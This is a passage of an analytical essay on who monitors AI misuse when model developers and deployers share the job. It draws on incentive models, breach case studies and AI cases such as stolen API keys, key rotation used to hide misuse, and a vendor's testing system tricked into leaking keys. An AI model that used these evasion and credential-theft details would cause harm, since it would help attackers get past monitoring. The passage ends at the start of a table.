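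*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems in general, explaining that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party with no exposure to it is likely to invest too little in reducing it. Contracts can divide losses between a model provider and a deployer, but they do not allocate anything to the person harmed.

A developer may face little legal risk even if victims sue. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) considers a company that followed best practice in its safeguards, but users bypassed them. Under American law, the bypass might break the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled practice for stopping such attacks. A company that installed no safeguards would be easier to hold liable, so the law may encourage developers to build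 reasonable safeguards but give them little reason to check how often people bypass them.

How much of the harm falls on outsiders depends on the misuser. A thief who steals an API key runs up a bill that the deployer must pay, so the deployer has a strong reason to watch for theft. This case is fairly close to Hui and colleagues' model. But a student who writes malware with a tutoring app costs the tutoring company almost nothing unless someone traces the malware back to the app.

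A deployer that sells a romance scam bot profits from the misuse, so no threshold or refund will persuade it to monitor. Only the developer's incentives matter. If the deployer does nothing and the developer bears 20 of the 100, the developer chooses an effort of 0.2. The total cost is then 46.4, only slightly below the 50 with no monitoring.

These numbers depend on the invented shares. If companies bore 80 of the 100, their best contract would give efforts of 0.8 and a total of 30.8, close to ideal. How close companies come to the ideal therefore depends largely on how much of the harm they bear through their reputation, regulation or customers.

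### Reputation

A developer whose model helps in a notorious crime may lose customers everywhere, and that loss could be far larger than any payment under a contract. Reputation probably works best as an incentive to monitor for rare, shocking cases, such as help with a biological weapon, because journalists and police would try hard to find out which model was involved. It is a weaker incentive to monitor for many small frauds that nobody connects to a model or to each other.

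Anthropic's unpopular data retention rule of June 2026 fits this pattern. A company that cared only about its contracts with deployers would have had little reason to impose it. Anthropic's staff may also care about preventing harm, which the economic models leave out.

However, concern for reputation can also discourage detection. If a company suffers when the public learns of misuse, it can protect itself by preventing the misuse or by not finding it.

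### Rules for one party or both

A regulator could require a minimum level of effort, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that the effect depends on which companies the rule covers. In the paper's model, a developer first makes a general-purpose AI system somewhat safe, a deployer then makes its own product safer, and the two share the revenue. In this setup, a weak rule that applies only to the deployer can make the final product less safe.

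In a simplified version, revenue is twice the product's level of safety, the developer and deployer share that revenue equally, and raising safety by some amount costs a company the square of that amount. With no rule, the developer raises safety to 0.5 and the deployer adds another 0.5, bringing it to 1. Each company makes a profit of 0.75.

If a regulator now requires deployers to reach 0.9, the developer can stop investing, because the deployer will have to reach 0.9 alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the deployer's falls to 0.09, and the product is less safe than before. Requiring the developer to reach 0.5 as well would prevent this. In one simulation by Laufer and colleagues with three deployers, a rule for deployers alone reduced safety in two of the three products, while rules for both the developer and the deployers avoided the problem.

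Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a similar supply chain in which minimum standards never reduce investment, though strict ones may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result partly to their simple cost function and to the absence of competition between deployers in their model. The dispute is hard to settle without data, but the danger that Laufer and colleagues identify is plausible for monitoring, because a developer could treat a deployer's legal duty to watch its users as a reason to watch them less itself.

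*Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) finds that a mandatory security standard makes a security provider work harder and serve more clients. But those clients then share the risk that an attack on one will spread to the others, and a high standard can leave society worse off. Similarly, if a strict monitoring rule led small deployers to rely on one developer's classifiers, a method of evading those classifiers would work against all of those deployers.

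The law could also address harm to outsiders directly, for instance by making the developer and deployer jointly liable. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recommends joint liability for risks that both can reduce, such as adversarial attacks. In the worked example, if the two companies had to pay for the full harm of 100, they would again want the best total of 30 and could use a threshold contract to reach it.

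### Repeated dealing

Hui and colleagues model a single contract, but companies often deal with each other for years. In *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market*, Ding and Yurcik (2005) model a client that repeatedly hires a security provider without seeing its effort. They find that the client should pay more after good results and less after bad ones. If the client could observe the provider's effort, a constant price would be enough.

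Ding and Yurcik assume that the client never slacks, so they solve only half of the problem, though they acknowledge that clients may become careless if the provider takes responsibility for losses. They also point out that results are a poor guide to effort over short periods, because an organisation that ignores software patches may go unharmed for years and a well-defended one may fall to an intense attack.

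OpenAI can already punish a deployer that ignores its warnings by cutting off access, which could matter much more than any fine. But OpenAI can do this only for misuse it has detected. The deployer has no comparable way to punish OpenAI for missing misuse. It can switch to another developer, but it can't easily tell which one monitors best, and it may prefer the one that bothers its users least.

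### A developer's many customers

A developer can spread the cost of a detector over thousands of deployers. Suppose a new fraud detector costs $1 million to build and would be worth $5,000 to each of 500 deployers. Its total value is $2.5 million, so somebody should build it. No deployer would build it alone, but the developer might.

Tsoy's model explains why the developer might still not build the detector. The developer benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates, which give it part of the value. If it can collect a third of the $2.5 million, it receives about $833,000 and doesn't build the detector. With 1,000 deployers, it would receive about $1.67 million and build it. The developer's return on safety therefore grows with its number of customers, but it may still invest less than is best for the whole industry. It also invests more when customers pay a subscription than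 when they pay per token, the unit of text by which developers usually charge for API use.

Tsoy finds that competition between deployers generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. This applies to accidents that cost the deployer money, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Tsoy's model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers. The finding is therefore more relevant to embarrassing mistakes than to misuse, such as someone using a chatbot to defraud a stranger.

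In Tsoy's model, deployers also invest less as the developer does more, and may stop investing. If a deployer wants 100 units of safety training, it adds 40 when the developer's work is worth 60 to it, and nothing when that work is worth 100. This is harmless when the developer's training data can replace the deployer's. But if a deployer stopped monitoring, its knowledge of who its users are would be lost, and no amount of investment by the developer could replace it.

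## Responsibility gaps in cloud and outsourced security breaches

The economic models assume that each party knows its duties and chooses how much effort to put into them. But two companies can also neglect a duty because neither thinks it is responsible for it. The best-documented examples come from data breaches involving a company and its suppliers, because investigators and lawyers have spent years arguing over who should have done what.

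A responsibility gap exists when no party performs a necessary duty because each one lacks it, disowns it or believes that another party has it. Suppose a thief steals a tutoring company's API key and spends a weekend using it to write phishing emails. There is a gap if the company expected the model developer to notice the jump in traffic, while the developer considered traffic on a valid key to be the company's responsibility. If the company had agreed to check its usage every day and its engineer forgot, the company was negligent, but there was no gap, because it knew the duty was its own. If the thief sent only ten ordinary-looking requests before the company replaced the key, perhaps nobody could have stopped the misuse.

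A useful test for a responsibility gap is whether a preventable harm would still have happened if every party had done exactly what it believed to be its job. If the harm would not have happened, someone was negligent. Many breaches involve both a gap and negligence, and outsiders can rarely be sure what a company believed.

Four well-known breaches illustrate four types of gap, though some fit the definition better than others:

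| Type of gap | Breach | What nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| An alert without action | Target, 2013 | Respond to malware alarms |
| Records withheld from the party who would look | Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023 | Check who was reading mailboxes at organisations without a premium licence |
| An optional safeguard that nobody required | Snowflake, 2024 | Make users prove their identity with more than a password |
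| A misread boundary | Capital One, 2019 | Stop a misconfigured server from handing its credentials to an outsider |

### Target's unanswered alarms

In late 2013 criminals stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, a large American retailer, along with the names and contact details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a detailed chronology. The committee's staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some of the dates are less certain than they look:

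- In September, an outside assessor certified that Target met the card industry's security standard.
- On 12 November, attackers entered Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor.
- Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected suspicious behaviour on a server.
- On 30 November, the attackers installed a program on the same server to move card data out of the network. Detection software made by FireEye, a security company, raised an urgent alert.
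- On 2 December, the attackers updated the program, which set off more alerts, and data began to leave.
- On 12 December, the US Justice Department contacted Target. Target's executives testified that this was how they learned of the breach.
- On 15 December, Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware. It told the public four days later.

Hui and colleagues use the case to illustrate how hard it is for a client and a security provider to share protection. But in the committee's account, FireEye's software alerted Target's own security team, which could have acted without asking anyone. The team had also not allowed the software to delete malware automatically. The team's job surely included responding to urgent alarms, so the failure was mostly Target's negligence and the case is a poor example of a responsibility gap.

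The Target breach looks more like a responsibility gap if one asks who was supposed to tell serious alarms from trivial ones. FireEye's alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee suggests that staff may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The software could identify the malicious program and the outside servers it would send the data to, but only Target's staff knew what normally happened on that server. Developers and deployers have the same problem with flags for AI misuse.

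Target had about two days between FireEye's first alert and the first theft of data. Removing the malware in that time would probably have kept most of the card numbers inside the network. A document making the security team responsible for alarms would have changed little, because that was already obvious. A rule for what happens when the team does nothing would have been more useful. For example, the software could have isolated the server unless someone objected within an hour, although a retailer might hesitate to allow this at the start of the Christmas shopping season.

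Target argued that it had taken the expected precautions. Its chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told a Senate committee that the company had firewalls, malware detection and other layers of protection, and cited the September certificate. But that certificate could not show whether anyone would respond to an alarm in November. The refrigeration contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services, had also been careless. It reportedly relied on a free anti-malware tool that did not scan in real time, and Target rarely asked such contractors for a second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone.

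The breach cost Target $148 million, according to a press estimate that Hui and colleagues cite. In 2017 Target paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia. It also agreed to put an executive in charge of a security programme and to separate its payment systems from the rest of its network. The settlement did not establish how responsibility for the alarms should have been divided between Target and its suppliers.

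### Exchange Online's premium logs

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email that Microsoft hosted for other organisations. It entered the accounts of 22 organisations and 503 related individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of officials and industry experts that interviewed 20 organisations. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft uses to certify that a user has logged in. With that key and a flaw in Microsoft's software, it could forge logins to almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

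Exchange Online can record each time someone opens an email, in a log called MailItemsAccessed. Customers could see this log only if they paid for a premium licence. The State Department had one, and its analysts had written their own alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual access to mailboxes. They noticed odd activity on 15 June, and the alarm went off repeatedly the next day. The alarm had given false positives before, and the activity could have been normal, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

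The Commerce Department did not have the premium licence. Microsoft told the department on 23 June that it was a victim, and at first dated the theft to 21 June. Later records showed that the group had been in the department's email since 6 June. Microsoft then switched on the detailed log but could not supply the earlier entries, because it had never collected them for customers on the cheaper licence. It shared some of its other internal records. British victims had no detailed logs either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying Microsoft's claims about earlier activity.

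State told the FBI that the group had been reading its mail since 13 June, so State noticed within about two days. The intruders had access at Commerce for 17 days before Microsoft warned the department. If Commerce had noticed as quickly as State, it could have raised the alarm on about 8 June, a week before State did.

However, free access to the log would probably not have been enough. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail because it is so large. State's alarm also drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. A small organisation with the log but no analyst would, like Target, have had evidence that nobody used.

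There was a responsibility gap in detection. Microsoft left this monitoring to customers but charged extra for the records it required, so customers without the records could not do it. Microsoft did not detect the forged passes itself. But the break-in was Microsoft's own failure. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. It stopped replacing such keys that year after an outage, and had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active. Nobody doubted that protecting the key was Microsoft's job, so a clearer division of duties would not have prevented the intrusion, though it might have shortened it.

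In July 2023, before the Board had started its review, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that it would widen access to its logs over the coming months. The company argued that logs "do not prevent attacks" but can help investigators afterwards. This is true of a log that nobody reads until later, but State used one to discover an attack that was still under way.

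The Board could not fine anyone, but it concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the key's theft on its website for six months. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. The Board recommended that cloud providers stop charging for security logs and keep them for at least six months.

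Under the July 2023 changes, standard-licence customers were due to get detailed email logs and more than 30 other types of record at no extra cost, and Microsoft raised their default log retention from 90 to 180 days. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* reports that the logs became available to all US federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service after a six-month trial.

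These changes left some smaller gaps. Microsoft (2024) sent customers a notice explaining how to add the new logs to mailboxes with customised audit settings, but an administrator who missed it could believe that Microsoft had switched the logs on for every mailbox. Even 180 days is short if an intruder stays hidden for years. According to Directions on Microsoft (2023), an independent analysis firm, Microsoft told customers to check for signs of the attackers as far back as April 2021. The firm's analyst Wes Miller noted that customers on the cheaper licence could not look back before June 2023.

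Some victims also ignored Microsoft's warnings because they thought they were spam. Congressman Don Bacon was suspicious of an email asking him to change his password, so he changed it without using the link. He learned that someone had broken into his account only when the FBI told him a month later. A deployer could easily mistake an AI developer's email about a stolen key for spam too.

### Snowflake's optional second factor

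Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024 a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to Snowflake customers' accounts, copied their data and tried to extort money from them. TechTarget's *Snowflake* dates the first known activity to 14 April, based on a timeline by Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the thefts. TechTarget reports that Snowflake became aware of unauthorised access on 23 May, more than five weeks later.

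Mandiant found that about 165 organisations were affected, as SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports. The victims included AT&T and Ticketmaster. According to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, the thieves allegedly took the personal information of more than 500 million people.

The group used passwords that malware had collected from other computers, in some cases years earlier, so it did not need to find a flaw in Snowflake's software. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts it used had already been exposed. The customers had not changed those passwords, restricted logins to known locations such as their own offices, or required a second login factor, which would have prevented anyone from logging in with only a stolen password.

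Snowflake offered multi-factor authentication but let customers decide whether to use it. It argued that the thefts did not result from a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its platform. The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike supported this account. Both were working with Snowflake, but the later reports do not contradict their finding.

The defence is accurate but incomplete, because Snowflake could have required a second factor and chose not to. Snowflake had also failed to protect a former employee's demonstration account with a second factor, and the thieves got into it, though it contained no sensitive data.

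Customers' administrators also had no simple way to require a second factor from every user in an account until Snowflake announced a setting for this on 9 July 2024. Some of the 165 organisations were probably negligent, knowing that passwords alone were unsafe. But when so many organisations make the same mistake, the default setting they all started with is worth examining too.

More clarity about duties would mainly have settled the blame here. Customers were already in charge of their own logins under the usual cloud division, and a better explanation might have persuaded only some of them to act. Snowflake instead took over part of the duty:

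- In September 2024, it announced that accounts created from October would require a second factor by default for all human users. The minimum length of new passwords rose from 8 characters to 14.
- In December 2024, it announced that it would block logins with only a password by November 2025.

The default would probably have stopped the 2024 thefts if Snowflake had introduced it early enough and applied it to existing accounts. It does not stop every theft of credentials, and the October 2024 rule did not cover accounts that programs use to communicate with each other. Attackers have also adapted. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that stolen or misused identities played a part in 83% of compromises, and described a shift towards deceiving people over the phone and stealing the tokens that connect one online service to another.

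The courts have not settled who was to blame. In October 2024 a judicial panel sent the federal lawsuits to one judge in Montana. It noted a common allegation that Snowflake worked under a "shared responsibility" model and was therefore jointly responsible with its clients for protecting the data. The plaintiffs base their argument that Snowflake shares the liability on a phrase that cloud providers use to explain which duties belong to the customer.

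A year later the judge refused to dismiss the main consumer case. The consumers argue that the theft would not have happened if Snowflake's clients had used a second authentication factor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). Two of those clients, Ticketmaster and LendingTree, also remained defendants. The surviving claims include negligence, according to Grande's *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (2025). Financial institutions and parents and students from Los Angeles schools won similar rulings against Snowflake that week. These decisions mean only that the claims are strong enough to continue.

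Some parties have ended their disputes without a ruling on fault. In December 2025, the US District Court for the District of Montana dismissed the Advance Auto Parts plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake at the request of both sides (*Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025). AT&T agreed to pay $177 million over two breaches, only one of which involved Snowflake. Miller (2026), in *AT&T data breach settlement gets final approval*, reported in October that millions of AT&T customers could now receive payments.

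The case has a close parallel in AI monitoring, where user identifiers are optional too.

### Capital One's misconfigured firewall

On 29 July 2019 Capital One, an American bank, announced that someone had taken data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The data came mostly from credit card applications and included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers. The bank kept the data on Amazon's cloud, and the thief, Paige Thompson, was a former Amazon engineer.

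The theft depended on how AWS's metadata service and Capital One's firewall worked together. A server on AWS can get temporary credentials from the metadata service, which has an internal address, and use them to open files stored elsewhere in the customer's account. In 2019 the metadata service answered any ordinary request from the server. Capital One had a firewall running on such a server, with a configuration error that let outsiders pass requests through it. Thompson used the firewall to request its credentials from the metadata service, then used them to copy the files. The credentials worked because Capital One had given the firewall permission to read far more data than it needed.

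Thompson took the data in March 2019, and for almost four months neither company noticed that a firewall had been reading customer files. On 17 July, a stranger emailed Capital One to say that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The bank confirmed the theft two days later.

Amazon said that its service had worked as designed and that Capital One's configuration was at fault. Capital One replied to a different criticism, that it should not have moved to the cloud. It argued that this type of vulnerability also exists in companies' own data centres, and that the cloud had helped it find and fix the problem quickly.

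Capital One could have blocked the attack by fixing the firewall or limiting its permissions, and Amazon could have done so by making the metadata service harder to exploit. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon in October 2019, arguing that its competitors had addressed this kind of attack years earlier.

In August 2020 the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving important systems to the public cloud, and for not correcting the weaknesses in time. The regulator supervises banks, so its decision to penalise only Capital One is little evidence of Amazon's share of the blame. Customers sued both companies, and Capital One later agreed to a $190 million settlement.

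There is little evidence that anyone at Capital One misread the boundary between the bank's responsibilities and Amazon's, although the breach is the usual example of such a misreading. The regulator's finding suggests that the bank had not worked out which risks it was taking on, but it does not show that the bank's engineers expected Amazon to block requests like Thompson's. They may have understood the division and made a configuration mistake, which would make the breach a case of negligence. A clearer explanation of the metadata service's weakness might have led them to restrict the firewall's permissions, but it would not have corrected a configuration error that they did not know about.

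Changing the technology was more promising. In November 2019 Amazon released a new version of the metadata service that requires the caller to obtain a session token first. A misconfigured firewall like Capital One's usually cannot forward the type of request needed to get one. But this was another optional safeguard, because customers had to turn off the old version themselves. Amazon did not begin releasing server types that accept only the new version by default until 2024. Customers who did nothing in the meantime had roughly the same exposure as Capital One.

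### What four failures can show

These cases show that gaps can persist in large organisations with money and skilled staff, and that naming a responsible party is often less effective than changing what happens when that party does nothing. Snowflake and Amazon changed default settings, and Microsoft began supplying records without requiring customers to buy them. The effect of these measures on later breaches is much harder to determine, since none of the companies has published a before-and-after comparison.

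The four cases cannot show how common responsibility gaps are, or how much they increase the risk of a breach, because all four are famous for having ended in one. Suppose that 90% of all companies divide their security duties badly, and that this has no effect on whether criminals succeed. About nine in ten breached companies would still have divided their duties badly, and investigators would find a gap that looked like a cause in each of those. To learn whether the gaps mattered, researchers would also have to study companies that were not breached.

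GAO's review of federal cloud systems is better evidence, because the auditors did not select systems because they had been breached. They also found agencies that did not always review the monitoring material their providers delivered. This suggests that unread warnings are fairly common and that most do not lead to a breach like Target's.

In the Exchange Online intrusion, State and Commerce used the same email service and faced the same attackers in the same month. State, which had the log and an alarm, noticed far sooner. But its security team also had years of practice at finding this kind of intrusion, so the log accounts for only part of the difference.

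Hindsight makes all four cases look simpler than they were. An investigator who knows that an alarm was real will naturally wonder why nobody acted on it, but Target's staff had to pick it out from whatever else arrived that weekend. Similarly, Capital One's firewall was one of many components that its engineers had to configure.

These breaches also became public because the thefts left evidence. Stolen card numbers appeared for sale, a stranger found bank data on a public website, and an email log recorded an intruder. Misuse of an AI model often leaves no such evidence, so the developer and deployer may never discover that each was relying on the other to watch for it.

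## Misuse of AI models reached through a deployer

The fullest public record of AI misuse through deployers' accounts comes from a lawsuit. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed someone using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images on Azure OpenAI, its service for selling access to OpenAI's models. It investigated and found the keys were stolen. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the thieves took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used Azure OpenAI to make thousands of harmful images.

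### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the software, others adapted it and sold access, and their buyers made the images. Many of the images were sexual and showed celebrities who had not consented.

A customer whose key the group was using could see little of this. Keys are the default way to log in to most Azure services, and Graeber's *Artificial authentication*, a guide from the security firm Red Canary, explains that a request made with a key carries no record of who sent it. Azure's basic log shows which model answered, how long the request was and most of the sender's network address, but not the text. To see the text, the customer had to put a separate gateway in front of the model and set it to log requests. A company that never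 made images might have noticed requests to an image model, but a company whose product made images all day would have seen only an increase in their number.

Microsoft was best placed to notice misuse of the image model on Azure because it could see the traffic and normally stored prompts and images for up to 30 days. OpenAI had trained the model but could not see that traffic.

Microsoft could not have found every intruder by looking for harmful images. Its complaint covers seven users it had not yet identified by name, and three of them do not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Microsoft could have detected those three only through their unusual use of the keys.

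Outsiders cannot tell how long the misuse lasted, because the complaint omits the dates of the first theft and of Microsoft's warning to the customers. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, about five months after the discovery, and obtained a court order to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The dates of the lawsuit are weak evidence of how quickly the misuse stopped, since a customer can replace a stolen key without waiting for a court.

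Microsoft's agreement made customers formally responsible for their keys by requiring them to control access to the service. Microsoft also advised them to monitor who could use their keys, replace the keys regularly, and preferably use a login tied to a person or program. But keys remained the default, so customers could ignore the advice and still use the service. The case most resembles the Snowflake thefts, where a safeguard was available but nobody required its use. Graeber recommends another option, accepting requests only from the customer's own networks, which would probably have blocked most of the group's traffic.

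Whether the customers were negligent depends on how they lost the keys. A company that leaves a key in public code is careless, but one whose key is stolen when criminals break into a supplier may not be. Microsoft's two accounts of how the group got the keys differ slightly. Microsoft wrote in its blog post that the group collected exposed credentials from public sources. In its complaint, filed the same day, it said it does not know exactly how the group obtained all of them.

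The group's tools also worked with other companies' models, and one member had a version for Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so no provider could see the whole operation from its own traffic. Microsoft learned more by suing. After the court unsealed the documents, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One tip, which may not be accurate, described a service with more than 3,500 users.

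### FoloToy's teddy bear

In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, reported on tests of AI toys. One of the toys was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that the bear gave details of how to find and light matches. The bear also discussed sex at length when the researchers raised the subject.

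On 14 November PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then suspended sales of all its products and began a company-wide safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. Both companies acted only after an outsider found the problem, and it is unclear how long Kumma had been on sale with it.

Whether this was misuse is debatable. OpenAI considered FoloToy to be in breach of its rules, which counts as misuse if the definition includes such breaches by deployers. But there is no sign that FoloToy wanted the bear to talk this way. A child who asks a teddy bear about matches is not misusing it, and the researchers were testing it. This is mainly a case of an unsafe product.

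The case was still a test of monitoring. OpenAI said its rules on protecting minors apply to every developer that uses its API and that "we monitor and enforce them", according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. Yet as far as is publicly known, PIRG found the problem first. This does not prove that OpenAI's monitoring failed, because there may have been few such conversations to detect before the researchers had theirs. The researchers acknowledged that children were unlikely to mention "kink" to a teddy bear, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

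A sexual conversation can also be acceptable in an app for adults, so OpenAI could not tell from the words alone that one came from a child's toy. It might have been able to tell from FoloToy's instructions to the model. If those instructions described a friendly bear for children, OpenAI could have checked the requests that included them for sexual content.

FoloToy was in a better position because it knew who its customers were, and its staff could have talked to the bear for an hour, as PIRG's researchers did, before putting it on sale. It may have assumed that GPT-4o's own safeguards were enough for children, while OpenAI expected FoloToy to add stricter ones. If so, FoloToy misunderstood which safeguards it was responsible for, but this is a guess about what it believed.

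The suspension removed OpenAI's model from the toy, but the toy remained available. AFP later reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The duty to monitor the bear's conversations had moved to a company that might not know why OpenAI had cut off access. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, welcomed the companies' response but called it "far from a systemic fix".

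### Deployers' keys in 2026

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes several operations in which attackers ran Claude with API keys stolen from other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers' systems and never broke into its own. A stolen key saves the attacker money and makes the attack look like the work of the key's owner.

One case involved affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it. They obtained a company's AI keys by breaking into its software suppliers, then used one of the keys for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. Anthropic detected the group, banned its accounts and contacted the authorities and the victims. Anthropic does not report whether the key's owner had noticed the extra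 usage.

The supplier, the owner and Anthropic could each have shortened those three weeks. The supplier might have known about the break-in, the owner could see its usage and replace the key, and Anthropic could see what the key was being used for. If the supplier did not realise that the stolen data included AI keys, or thought the owner would find out some other way, nobody would have told the owner to replace them. That would be a misunderstanding about where the supplier's responsibility ended and the owner's began, a boundary that the usual diagrams of developers and deployers do not show. In another intrusion, the same criminals went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so an owner that checks its AI bill once a month would notice far too late.

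A French-speaking hacktivist operated for longer, using only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month in spring 2026. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The keys came from software packages that their owners had left in public view. The hacktivist rotated between keys, which mixed the attack traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic.

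The owners were careless to expose their keys, but rotating among them made the theft hard for any one owner to notice. Suppose the hacktivist used $3,000 worth of Claude in the month, spread evenly over 30 keys. Each owner's bill would rise by $100, which is a 2% increase for a deployer that normally spends $5,000 a month. An ordinary busy week could easily cause that. Only the company running the model could compare the keys and notice similar work on all of them.

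In a third operation, a criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's production keys for several developers' models, then used them to keep attacking the vendor and others. A follow-on campaign tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by using similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed. Only the vendor could see its usage at every developer, and it had left working keys where a test could reach them, so the theft looks more like negligence than a responsibility gap.

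Anthropic cites thefts like these as a reason to keep records, and its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards check for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. But none of the cyberattacks in the September report used Claude Fable or Mythos, the models covered by Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026. Anthropic could therefore catch some thefts without that rule, though perhaps more slowly.

### Resellers and hidden deployers

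Some attackers buy access to AI models instead of stealing it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November that AI was reducing attackers' costs, largely because hacking software was widely available alongside "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The statement groups open models with resellers, so it does not show how many attacks depended on resold access.

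Resellers can charge very little because someone else often pays. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports discounts of 70% to 90%, which would cut a $200 subscription to between $20 and $60. Okta sells protection against account theft, so it has an interest in the problem. It found that criminals had opened some of the accounts with fake details and taken over others from their owners.

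When a reseller has opened an account itself, there is no honest owner to warn, as there is when a criminal has taken over someone else's account. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one, and it can require account holders to prove their identity.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which would be hard to notice. The accusation warrants some caution because the two companies compete, but Anthropic's report gives specific figures and techniques.

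Moonshot's customers were trying to use Kimi, not Claude. One, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Claude received the request, but only Moonshot could know who the customer was, and Moonshot had disguised its own identity. Anthropic could close the accounts that carried the request, but it could not stop the customer from sending more requests to Kimi.

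A network of fake dating apps presented a similar problem. Its operator used Claude for conversation, through many throwaway organisations, and other developers' models for other tasks. The deployer was running the fraud, so there was no gap in responsibility between it and Anthropic. The more important division was between the developers, because each could see only part of the operation. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other developers what it had found.

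Buyers of cheap access can also become victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude but secretly connected customers to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A business that used the service could therefore have had its own Anthropic account sold to another reseller.

### Warnings that led someone to act

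There seems to be no detailed public account of a developer warning a deployer about misuse and the deployer then stopping it. The nearest example, from around the start of September 2026, involves people with their own Claude accounts. Malware on their computers copied their login sessions, which thieves used to enter the accounts and exhaust their quotas, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026).

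Anthropic detected the activity, signed the users out to end the stolen sessions, and removed saved payment methods. It also emailed the users and refunded unauthorised charges. Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* (2026) adds that the public learned of this only because some users posted the emails on social media. Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts the thieves accessed.

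This division of work was sensible because Anthropic could end the sessions at once, but only the users could clean their computers. A user who ignored the email and logged in again could have had the new session stolen too. Anthropic describes this happening in a related scheme, where malware kept sending criminals new credentials after the old ones had stopped working. A deployer that replaced a stolen key but put the new one in the same public file could lose that key in the same way.

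Deployers have probably acted on warnings many times, since Microsoft routinely emails customers about confirmed abuse and Anthropic says it contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates. But neither company describes what the recipients did next, and a deployer that replaces its key the same afternoon and loses a few hundred dollars has no reason to tell anyone.

### Who writes the record

Most of what is known comes from the company that detected the misuse:

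| Case | Known to have noticed | Main public account | Known duration | Closest type of gap |
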